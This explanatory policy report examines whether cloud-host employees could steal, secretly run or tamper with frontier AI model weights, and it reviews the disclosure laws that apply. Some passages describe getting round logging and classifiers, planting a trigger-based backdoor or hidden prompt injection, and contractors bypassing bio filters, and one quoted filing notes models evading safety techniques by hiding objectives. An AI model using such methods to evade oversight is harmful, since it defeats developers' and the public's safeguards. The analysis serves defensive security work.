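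OpenAI's promise is harder to break because it is less specific. Habryka's argument doesn't apply to OpenAI in the same form, since OpenAI hasn't publicly promised to withstand a corporate espionage team at Microsoft.

In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it protected weights with access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. It also had a team working on insider risk. These measures resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI can use them on machines it rents, but it has to rely on the hosts' own controls on the services that Microsoft and Amazon run.

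OpenAI's general security pages are mainly for customers who want to know what happens to their data, and are little help in judging what a host's employees can do with the model.

OpenAI's most direct public statement about host staff is still its 2024 call for better AI hardware, which was a goal for the industry rather than a promise about Azure. OpenAI wanted to keep weights from "unauthorized" cloud engineers and technicians but did not say who could authorize access.

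That matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because Microsoft's licence might let it authorise its own researchers to use the weights without asking OpenAI each time. Such use wouldn't be theft, so a policy against theft wouldn't necessarily restrict it, and only the unpublished contract could.

Microsoft's and Amazon's own safety policies don't close the gap, because neither seems to cover a model that the company only hosts.

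In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that made a voluntary commitment to the White House to invest in "insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased model weights, and to limit access to people whose jobs require it. It treats weights as the core intellectual property of the company making the commitment, so a host could keep it by guarding its own models carefully, whatever access its staff had to another company's models.

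## How many host employees could reach the weights, and how likely is misuse?

Habryka and Karnofsky's disagreement over the word "insider" was partly about how many people it covers. Habryka thought it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included host staff with access to systems that process Claude's weights. He and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100 people when they read Anthropic's policy, presumably because they were thinking of Anthropic's own employees.

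Habryka didn't explain how he arrived at the larger number, but a rough calculation can easily produce one of that size. If Claude ran in 40 data centres and each let 50 people onto the server floor, that alone would make 2,000 people. Both inputs are invented, but neither is unreasonably high for a model that several of the world's largest cloud companies host.

After Karnofsky explained that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, Habryka wrote of "hundreds" of people with both the opportunity and a motive to take them. He added that the number might be only tens, since he didn't know whom Anthropic had authorised at other companies. Karnofsky gave no number, but he thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders with authorised access, and he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had it. If he was right and 50 to 100 Anthropic employees had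 such access, the total would be below 200.

These estimates can all be roughly right, because they count different people. A technician who replaces broken accelerators is one of the 2,000 to 3,000 but not one of those with authorised access. Many people in the larger group would fail if they tried to read the weights. For instance, if AWS's description of its Nitro servers is correct, an AWS administrator has no way to read the weights on a machine that Anthropic rents. Habryka's argument about physical access concerned a team with time and equipment, and few technicians have either.

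The estimates date from November 2025 and cover only Claude. Anthropic has since added SpaceX as a host and started running some models on Azure, so the number of host employees who could reach the weights has probably grown. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for OpenAI's models, and no developer or host appears to have confirmed a figure.

### Why the number matters

Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. This rate is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real one. With 75 people, the middle of the range Habryka had expected, the chance that at least one tries is about 0.08% a year, or once in 1,300 years. With 2,500 people, it is about 2.5% a year, or once in 40 years.

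The exact formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is each person's yearly chance and n is the number of people. When the chances are this small, the result is close to n times p, so 33 times as many people means about 33 times the risk.

Security measures can matter as much as the number of people with access. The table adds three measures one at a time, again with invented figures. Screening keeps out half of the people who would have tried to steal the weights. Monitoring then stops four in five of the remaining attempts before the weights leave. Under the third measure, a thief also needs a colleague's help, and one colleague in 100 would agree.

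| Illustrative yearly chance | 75 people | 2,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody attempts a theft | 0.08% | 2.5% |
| Somebody attempts it despite screening | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| An attempt also gets past monitoring | 0.008% | 0.25% |
| The thief also finds an accomplice | 0.00008% | 0.0025% |

Needing an accomplice reduces the risk of theft far more than any other factor, which is the reason to require two people to approve access to weights. With that rule, even the group of 2,500 would produce a successful theft only once in 40,000 years.

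The last row is probably too optimistic. A thief would pick a friend or somebody with the same grievance, rather than a random colleague. A manager can pressure a subordinate, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit two people who never learn about each other. On the other hand, the calculation doesn't include the chance that a colleague who refuses may report the thief.

Logging helps less than the table might suggest if nobody reads the logs until later. A record of who opened a file can deter a thief or help convict one, but only an alert that someone acts on within hours or days can stop a large transfer.

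The calculation also treats everyone as equally likely to steal. An intelligence service that wants the weights would search the group for someone who has debts, has a relative it can threaten or sympathizes with its cause. A larger group gives it more candidates, but the risk then depends mostly on how badly an outsider wants the model.

### Copying, secret use and alteration

Stealing a copy is only one way host staff could misuse a model. It is hard because the thief has to move terabytes of data out of the host's systems, but it is serious because the developer can't get the copy back.

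Somebody at a host could instead run the model where it already is, without leaving a record. Nothing large would leave the building, so limits on outgoing data wouldn't help. The person would need some of the host's accelerators and a way to start the model outside the usual logging and safety classifiers. On Bedrock, Amazon operates the software the person would have to bypass, whereas on a machine that Anthropic rents, Amazon's staff would first have to defeat Nitro. The work would show up as accelerators in use without a paying customer, but a large cloud company always has machines running tests and internal jobs.

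Developers have trouble recording all use of their own models. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's offline monitoring, which checks activity afterwards, doesn't yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a much larger gap that Anthropic disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use stopped dangerous biology requests from being blocked or logged on the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models in that period.

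Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors and other users had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to attack the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the gap lasted eleven months on a platform that Anthropic ran itself, even though nobody was trying to hide it. A host engineer who deliberately ran a private copy of the model would have no reason to keep transcripts.

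Altering the model is harder to do well, because it takes skill in training models as well as control of the files. Someone who could replace the weights on a running service might retrain a copy to write insecure code whenever a request mentions a particular company and to behave normally otherwise. A developer can defend against this by calculating a short fingerprint of the true weights and having servers refuse any file that doesn't match, although on Bedrock Amazon would have to run that check.

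A cruder method is to leave the weights untouched and change the inference software so that it adds a hidden instruction to certain customers' requests. A fingerprint of the weights wouldn't detect this, but attestation of the software could. The developer could also send the service test questions and compare the answers with those from its own copy of the model, though the questions would be unlikely to contain a secret trigger by chance.

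Secret use of the weights is probably the most likely of these harms, because it doesn't require a large data transfer or much expertise, and because the employee can rationalize it as borrowing. Altering the weights is probably the least likely, but it could harm far more people at once, since every customer of that host might be using the altered model.

### What secret use could offer someone seeking power

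Anybody can buy access to Claude, so the advantage of secret use is that there are no classifiers, the developer can't see the requests, and the model may not be publicly available.

Hacking is the clearest example. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's collaborative effort to secure important software, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Anthropic wants software makers to fix them, but someone secretly running the same kind of model could hide the flaws it found and use them to break into a competitor, a newspaper or a government department.

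A secret user might also need fewer helpers. Someone trying to take control of a company or a state normally depends on many people to plan, write software, read intercepted messages and produce propaganda, and any of them can refuse or go to a journalist. Many copies of a capable model could do some of that work once the user had trained it not to refuse.

A host that builds its own models could speed up its research by secretly using a model it hosts. According to The Next Web, Claude now writes a large majority of Anthropic's production code, and Anthropic says its research is significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. A rival can get much of this benefit by paying for Claude, so secret use would add most with an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

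None of this would give anyone soldiers or legal authority, and the people they wanted to overpower would have strong models too. It would also take a lot of hardware. An engineer could perhaps hide one server for a weekend, which is enough to look for flaws in a few programs. Running thousands of copies of a model for months would need a budget and an explanation. A senior executive could provide those much more easily, for example by calling the work a confidential internal project.

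### When executives decide

An employee acting alone has to get past the host's controls, while executives acting for the company can have them changed. The chance that executives do this to steal weights depends on whether a few people think the theft is worth the risk, not on how many technicians the host employs.

In November 2025, Habryka also guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of such a theft. He thought there was a 6% chance that any of the three would consider it worthwhile and attempt it within the next year. That year has ended without any public sign of an attempt, but this barely tests his guess, since he thought an attempt was unlikely and a successful theft might stay secret.

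He also gave an example of how Microsoft might weigh the decision. Suppose that 30% of its market value depends on whether it has the best model, and that stealing a rival's weights makes this 10 percentage points more likely. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value. If there is a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss is a tenth of the penalty, so the theft pays only if the penalty is less than 30% of the company's value. For a company worth $3 trillion, the expected gain would be $90 billion and the break-even penalty $900 billion.

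The result depends heavily on the chance of being caught. If that chance is 50%, the theft pays only when the penalty is below 6% of the company's value, or $180 billion.

A 10% chance of exposure looks too low. Engineers would have to extract the weights, get them running and use them, and researchers elsewhere in the company might ask where the improvement came from. Any of these people could report it, now or in five years. The assumed gain also looks too high, at least for Microsoft. Microsoft already has a licence to OpenAI's weights, and a stolen copy of Claude would soon be out of date and wouldn't include Anthropic's training methods.

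The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak argued against Habryka on the social network X. He thought Microsoft would lose far more if it were caught than it could gain from the theft. He said the theft would almost certainly be a felony, executives would go to prison, prosecutors would probably charge the company as well, and Microsoft would never fully recover. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero.

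Habryka agreed the theft looked like a poor bet at the time, but thought that could change within months as the best models became more valuable. He pointed to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests even though it had less to gain and faced huge consequences. He also thought a company might succeed in blaming an individual.

Large companies do commit crimes that look foolish afterwards, as Volkswagen did. Its shares lost about a third of their value in the first two trading days after the scandal broke in 2015, which is close to the break-even loss in Habryka's example. A cloud company might suffer more, because its business is looking after other companies' secrets. Amazon and Google would also be harming a company in which they own large stakes.

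Six per cent a year therefore seems too high for a theft that a host commits to improve its products. The commercial argument applies less to an executive who wants the model for personal ends and cares less about the share price. Habryka's three companies also don't include SpaceX, which began to host Claude six months later, owns a direct competitor and has no known stake in Anthropic. There is no sign that SpaceX has attempted such a theft, but it has fewer financial reasons than Amazon or Google to protect Anthropic.

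### The Google engineer who stole AI secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, which hosts other developers' models, stole Google's own AI secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's TPUs and GPU systems, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding was founding an AI company in China at the time, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

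A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to one year less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, he is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

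Like a rogue engineer at a host, Ding used a trusted position to take AI technology for a business of his own. He joined Google in 2019 and started stealing three years later, when a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, so a background check at hiring probably wouldn't have stopped him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's finding that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. Yet the theft went on for about a year at a company with a strong reputation for security. A sentence of less than a year may not deter somebody who hopes to found a company with what they take.

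But Ding took documents, and weights are much harder to steal. Two thousand pages might fill 100 megabytes, while two terabytes of weights would be 20,000 times as large. Opening design documents also looks normal because engineers need them for their jobs, but hardly anyone at a host needs to open the weights.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft complied by hiring "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances who carried out the engineers' instructions.

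An engineer in China might briefly describe a job, such as installing an update to fix a bug, and give the escort the commands. The escort then copied and pasted them into the government's system. But the escorts often knew much less about software than the engineers they supervised. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. A former Microsoft engineer said the escorts would have no idea if a program with a harmless name like "fix_servers" did something malicious.

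Microsoft replied that its workers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it trained the escorts to protect sensitive data. A former vice president who helped develop the arrangement said that safeguards such as audit logs left minimal risk. Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Defense Department, and it didn't mention operations in China or foreign engineers.

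Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's systems that July. In August the Pentagon sent the company a letter about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether the engineers had done any harm, according to ProPublica. In September the Pentagon banned vendors from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. Congress put a ban into law that December, according to *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025).

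These reports did not establish that any engineer in China stole or damaged anything. They also concerned government data, and there is no public evidence that Microsoft used escorts on the servers that run OpenAI's models. When ProPublica asked other cloud companies whether they used escorts, Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record, and Oracle didn't respond.

The case is still relevant to weights because the engineers worked for a host and maintained a customer's machines. A list of people with authorised access would have included the escort but not the engineer who wrote the commands. If a host used a similar arrangement for AI servers, more people would be able to affect the weights than had authorised access to them.

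It also weakens the case for the accomplice rule in the earlier calculation, which assumes that a thief needs a dishonest colleague. If the second person can't tell a repair from a theft, an honest colleague could approve the theft by mistake. The formal controls that Microsoft publishes for Azure have the same weakness if a manager approves an access request without understanding what the engineer will do with it.

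### The contractors who used Mythos

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that outside workers had misused its models. A few contractors at data-labelling companies, which hire people to write and rate training examples, exploited a flaw to get an API key, the code that lets a program use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests.

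Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April. The company contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, but the route had already been open for several weeks. Nobody took weights or customers' data, according to The Next Web.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes what may be the same incident, though neither account establishes that it is. In that account, a contractor's employee gave colleagues access to the model, and the group had guessed where to find it from the way Anthropic named earlier models. They reportedly gave it only simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

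Like host staff, these contractors worked for other companies, which vetted them. Anthropic found that many of those companies' checks couldn't have stopped even the less skilled of the people who might want to make a biological weapon, and that such a person could probably have got a job testing Anthropic's models before April 2026. Cloud companies probably screen their engineers more carefully than a data-labelling company screens temporary workers, but Anthropic relies on another company's screening in both cases.

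The contractors had far less power than a Bedrock engineer. They could send questions to a model and read the answers, and Anthropic could cut them off within minutes of finding the key. They never controlled the machines, so they couldn't have copied the weights or erased the records. The incident is evidence about secret use rather than theft, and suggests that some people will use a model without permission if they find a way in.

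### Has anyone at a host stolen weights?

There appears to be no public case of a host's employee stealing a customer's model weights. The closest known episode at a host was in 2024, when Microsoft engineers reportedly downloaded OpenAI software without following the agreed procedures. It is unclear whether that software included weights.

In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models, according to the company's chief executive. Mistral had given the customer the files for its own use, so the employee didn't have to break into anything. The leak became public only because somebody posted the model online, whereas a thief who wanted to profit from a model, or a government that wanted to use it, would keep quiet.

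The clean record is evidence against frequent theft, but it is of little use for judging the risk of rare theft. If the chance of a theft were 2.5% a year, there would still be a 93% chance of three years without one. At 0.08% a year, that chance would be 99.8%. Since three years without a theft are likely at either rate, we can't use the record to determine whether the group of people who might try is closer to 75 or 2,500.

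## What must be disclosed about host staff, and what has been?

If an employee of a host stole a developer's weights, the public might never hear about it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union has a code of practice for them. All four cover the security of weights, but their duties apply to developers, and incident reports go to officials rather than the public.

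### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) was above $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must include how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA archive of AI laws, 2025).

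The clause covers both internal and external parties, so it applies to host staff, such as an Amazon technician, whether or not they count as "insiders", a word whose meaning Habryka and Karnofsky dispute. But Anthropic could probably satisfy the clause with a general description of its security, because the law doesn't require a developer to list its hosts or discuss their employees.

The law doesn't define "unreleased". It most naturally means weights that the developer hasn't published for anyone to download, which would include those of every Claude model. A developer could argue that it means weights of models that aren't on sale yet. The clause would then cover Anthropic's internal Model 2 but not the copies of Claude in Bedrock.

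The clause also leaves out some of what host staff could do. Someone who secretly ran a model on the host's own machines might not modify or transfer the weights. And if Microsoft's licence allows its researchers to use OpenAI's weights, that use isn't unauthorised.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to weights, or theft of them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Another category covers catastrophes, such as an AI-run cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage, but only if harm has already happened. If an engineer copied Claude's weights and sold them to a competitor, the developer would probably not have to report it.

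An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers limited some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, which now cover only a developer's employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. The bill therefore wouldn't protect an Amazon technician who reported a problem with Claude's security, although California's general whistleblower law might.

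That technician could still report an incident as a member of the public. The state must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review anyone else's. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state will publish anonymous, combined information about them once a year, but this might not reveal whether a host was involved.

SB 53 makes a developer's published promises enforceable. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework or making a misleading statement about it. If Anthropic promised in its framework that no host employee could read Claude's weights, California's attorney general could sue if that was false, unless Anthropic had made the statement reasonably and in good faith. This makes specific promises more valuable, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague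 ones.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed, it would have required developers to report some incidents before anyone was hurt. The law firm Alston & Bird says developers would have had 72 hours to report events that raised the risk of critical harm, including unauthorised use of a model and unauthorised disclosure of its weights. These categories could have covered both theft and secret use by host staff.

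Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, keeps the 72-hour deadline but requires a report of stolen weights only if somebody dies or is hurt.

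New York's clause on "internal or external parties" is the same as California's. But New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the matter, while California requires it only to describe its approach. A New York regulator therefore has a somewhat better argument for rejecting a framework that barely mentions hosts.

New York also lets its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, make rules. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Without a new law, it could probably require developers to publish how many host employees can reach their weights. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's agency has no such broad power. It also warns that federal agencies may challenge both states' laws under President Trump's executive order against state rules that they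 consider too burdensome.

Developers must also tell the office who owns them, though that wouldn't show who can open the weights. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded company must name only those who own at least 50%. OpenAI would have to name Microsoft if it files as a private company, while Anthropic wouldn't have to name Amazon or Google if it files as a publicly traded one.

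After an incident at a host, a developer could argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. For example, Anthropic could blame Amazon for an incident on Bedrock, even though Anthropic would have had the duty to report it.

### Illinois's audits

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that the law requires yearly independent audits, which California and New York do not. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

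The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the clause on "internal or external parties" and the rule that a developer must report stolen weights only if someone dies or is hurt. The developer has 72 hours to report, as in New York.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any important failures and assesses its internal controls, including whether senior staff are responsible for making the developer, "its employees, and its contractors" follow the rules.

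The word "contractors" might extend the audit to hosts. Amazon is a contractor in the ordinary sense when Anthropic pays it for servers, so an auditor could ask who at Anthropic checks Amazon's controls. Amazon's status is less clear for Bedrock, because Amazon runs and sells that service itself and the law doesn't define "contractors". The law also doesn't clearly require a host to open its records to the developer's auditor.

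The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These reports could be the first published independent checks on how a developer protects its weights at a host, but they probably won't start appearing until well into 2028.

### Does a host count as a developer?

In all three states, a developer is a company that trains a model. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law as excluding companies that only "use, deploy, license, host" or build on other companies' models. California's and Illinois's laws should exclude them too, because their definitions are almost the same. CoreWeave and TensorWave therefore have no duties under these laws if they only rent machines to OpenAI, however many of their staff have access to those machines.

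Microsoft, Amazon and Google also train models, so they become frontier developers if they train one above the threshold. Even then, their duties mainly concern their own models. California's law, for example, requires a company to report incidents that involve "one or more of its frontier models". For Amazon, "its" more naturally means the models that Amazon trained. A lawyer could argue that it also covers Claude when Amazon runs it, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes the "storage" of a model.

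A host could also become a developer by retraining another company's model. It would apparently have to use more than 10^26 calculations of its own, so light training to adapt a model to a product wouldn't be enough.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate "a frontier model". Because the requirement isn't limited to the developer's own models, Amazon might have to file a statement to run Claude there. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, but not access to weights.

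### The EU's Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals more directly with the places where host staff work. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes its requirement to restrict "physical access to data centers and other sensitive working environments to required personnel only". Developers must also have these sites inspected regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

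The Code requires developers to specify which attackers they are defending against, including insiders. Developers must also do background checks on "employees and contractors" who have, or might get, access to model parameters, which include the weights. "Might" could cover an engineer who has no access today but can request it. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded such engineers.

Oracle is one of OpenAI's contractors, so the Code's wording probably covers Oracle's technicians. In practice, OpenAI would have to rely on Oracle to do the background checks and allow the inspections.

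The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026.

Companies that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If a host employee stole a leading model's weights, the theft would probably count as such a breach even if nobody was hurt, so Anthropic might have to report it to the EU but not to California.

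*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the US think tank CSIS, found that nearly all the state and international rules it examined require security measures such as protecting weights. It also notes that companies often publish their safety protocols in redacted form.

| Rule | Does it cover host staff? | When must a developer report stolen weights? | What will the public see? | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
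| California's SB 53 | Yes, as "internal or external parties", but developers needn't discuss them separately | Within 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | Redacted framework; combined incident information each year from 2027 | AGORA |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same wording, but developers must give details | Within 72 hours, if the theft causes death or injury | Redacted framework; combined incident information each year from 2028 | New York State Senate |
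| Illinois's SB 315 | Same wording; audits may cover contractors | Within 72 hours, if the theft causes death or injury | Redacted framework and audit reports from 2028; combined incident information from 2029 | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as contractors and people with access to data centres | Probably within five days, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Model and incident reports go to the AI Office | ASIS International, BCLP |

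### What Microsoft and Amazon publish

Microsoft revised its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2026 to match the scope of the laws in California, New York and the EU. Like those laws, the framework mainly covers a company's own models, even though Microsoft also runs infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some details in Microsoft's framework would be useful if they applied to partners' models. For its most dangerous future models, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It promises to publish each model's risk rating and relevant test results, but not how many people can access the weights.

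Amazon discloses more. The main promises in its Frontier Model Safety Framework also cover only its own models, but an appendix describes company-wide security practices, which should apply to the people who run Claude on Bedrock. Amazon does background checks on its employees where local law allows and watches for unusual access to sensitive material. People who build and run its data centres can't log in to the software there, and engineers don't get privileged access to services they don't build or operate. Amazon keeps records of physical access for at least ten years.

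The appendix lists services that no human operator can get into, including Amazon's key service and the EC2 servers that run on Nitro. Bedrock isn't on the list. Amazon published the framework for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, ten months before it announced Mantle, so the omission may only reflect Bedrock's older design. For services that aren't on the list, Amazon describes tools that let engineers read logs and run approved operations without entering the servers. Engineers can still get emergency access to some of them, after checks and with logging. Amazon doesn't say how many engineers could do this.

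Amazon's published results are also about its own models. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covers one of Amazon's Nova models. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a transparency report under an international scheme that began with the G7 countries, also describes tests of Nova. Readers can only infer from Amazon's general practices how it protects Claude.

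### The developers' frameworks

In December 2025, Anthropic shared its framework for complying with SB 53. It had supported the law because it thought developers "should be transparent about how they assess and manage" risks. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May for both SB 53 and the EU's Code, and said it covers security and incident response, among other subjects.

It is unconfirmed whether either framework explains what host staff can do. SB 53 doesn't require companies to explain this, and Anthropic's RSP and February Risk Report don't make it clear. The companies may have explained it to a regulator in confidence without the public knowing.

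### Cloud audit reports

Cloud companies often cite SOC 2 reports as evidence of good security. In these reports, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Management describes the controls and the auditor tests them. In the more thorough version, called Type 2, the auditor checks whether the controls worked over several months. For example, the auditor might sample requests for server access and check that the right person approved each one.

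Microsoft says that its products meet SOC 2 and that it uses the standard to protect its frontier models. A SOC 2 Type 2 report on Azure would be better evidence about temporary access than Microsoft's own description, because an outside auditor checks the records.

A company can pass a SOC 2 audit without the auditor considering model weights. The auditor tests only the controls in the agreed scope, which for a cloud company usually focuses on customer data. In the service that Microsoft runs, OpenAI's weights aren't customer data. It is unconfirmed whether any SOC 2 report on Azure or Bedrock covers access to another company's weights.

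The public rarely sees the full reports because companies usually share them with customers under confidentiality agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic can probably read their hosts' reports. A SOC 3 report is a shorter public version that leaves out the detailed tests and results.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Before it could sell shares to the public, Anthropic had to disclose the important risks to its business to investors in an S-1 filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

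Of the reported warnings, the one Forlini described comes closest to covering host staff, but it is about hosts gaining business information, not weights. A filing of this length probably also includes a warning about security breaches at suppliers, as technology companies' prospectuses usually do. Investors would learn from such a warning that a theft could happen, but not how many people at Amazon could carry it out.

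A prospectus is also a poor place to look for that number, because it is meant to help investors judge the company, and US regulators don't check every claim in it. According to the cover of Anthropic's filing, no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Investors can sue over misleading statements, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to be careful, but a general warning is usually enough to protect it.

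### The case for silence

Hosts and developers have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A foreign intelligence service would want to know how many people can approve access to Claude's weights and where they work, and a thief would want to know how much data can leave the network before an alarm goes off. All three states let developers redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must explain the redactions where they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

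Contracts may also limit what the companies can disclose. Anthropic might breach its agreement with Amazon by describing Amazon's controls, and Amazon might reveal Anthropic's secrets by describing how it stores the weights. Microsoft promises to share lessons with other organisations but to be "judicious" about sensitive security information.

Published counts of staff with access could also mislead. A host that honestly counted everyone who could request access would look worse than one that counted only the people who have it today. The second host might get more business without being any safer.

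These are strong arguments against publishing names, office locations, alarm settings and network limits, but much weaker ones against publishing totals. A spy who learns that 300 people at a host can request access still has to find one of them, and job advertisements and professional networking sites are more useful for that. Amazon's advertisements already describe the work of Mantle's engineers. If a total is small enough to help identify particular people, the host can publish a range, such as "fewer than 20".

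Amazon also let NCC Group publish its review of Nitro, which shows that a company can release audit results without giving much away. Both Amazon and Microsoft publicly explain how their engineers get temporary access. Disclosing the number of those engineers would probably help a thief no more than describing the approval process does.

Confidentiality clauses are an obstacle to disclosure, but the companies that wrote them can agree to an exception. A standard definition of each kind of access would make the numbers comparable. Requiring companies to publish the numbers every year would give managers a reason to reduce them.

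### A short disclosure

A host and a developer could together answer the main questions on one page. The table shows what they might publish about a model that the host runs as its own service. All the answers are invented.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| How many host employees and contractors can read or copy the weights with their current permissions? | None |
| How many more could get permission by asking? | 20 to 50 engineers who maintain the inference software |
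| How many could change the permissions, or the software that handles the weights? | 50 to 100 administrators and programmers |
| How many can physically reach the machines? | 2,000 to 3,000 technicians, guards and contractors |
| Who approves access to the weights? | Two people, one at the host and one at the developer |
| Who sees the access logs? | The host's security team immediately, and the developer within a day |
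| Who has tested these controls, and how? | An outside security company spent six weeks trying to get the weights using a host engineer's account; it found two flaws, and the host has fixed them |

The number of people with physical access would probably be the largest, and could look alarming on its own. The test results would help readers interpret it, because 3,000 technicians who can't decrypt anything may be less dangerous than five administrators who can. Readers would also learn whether the host could approve access without the developer's agreement, which would matter most if the host's executives wanted the weights.

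Companies would need a separate page for machines that the developer rents, because the developer controls the software on them. Microsoft and OpenAI should also state whether Microsoft's licence lets it give the weights to its own researchers without asking OpenAI.

Collecting the numbers shouldn't be difficult. Amazon says it regularly audits the groups of employees who have permission to use its live systems, and Microsoft's approval software must already record who can request each role. Counting the people who can physically reach the machines would be harder at a host with many contractors, but data centres keep lists of the people they let in.

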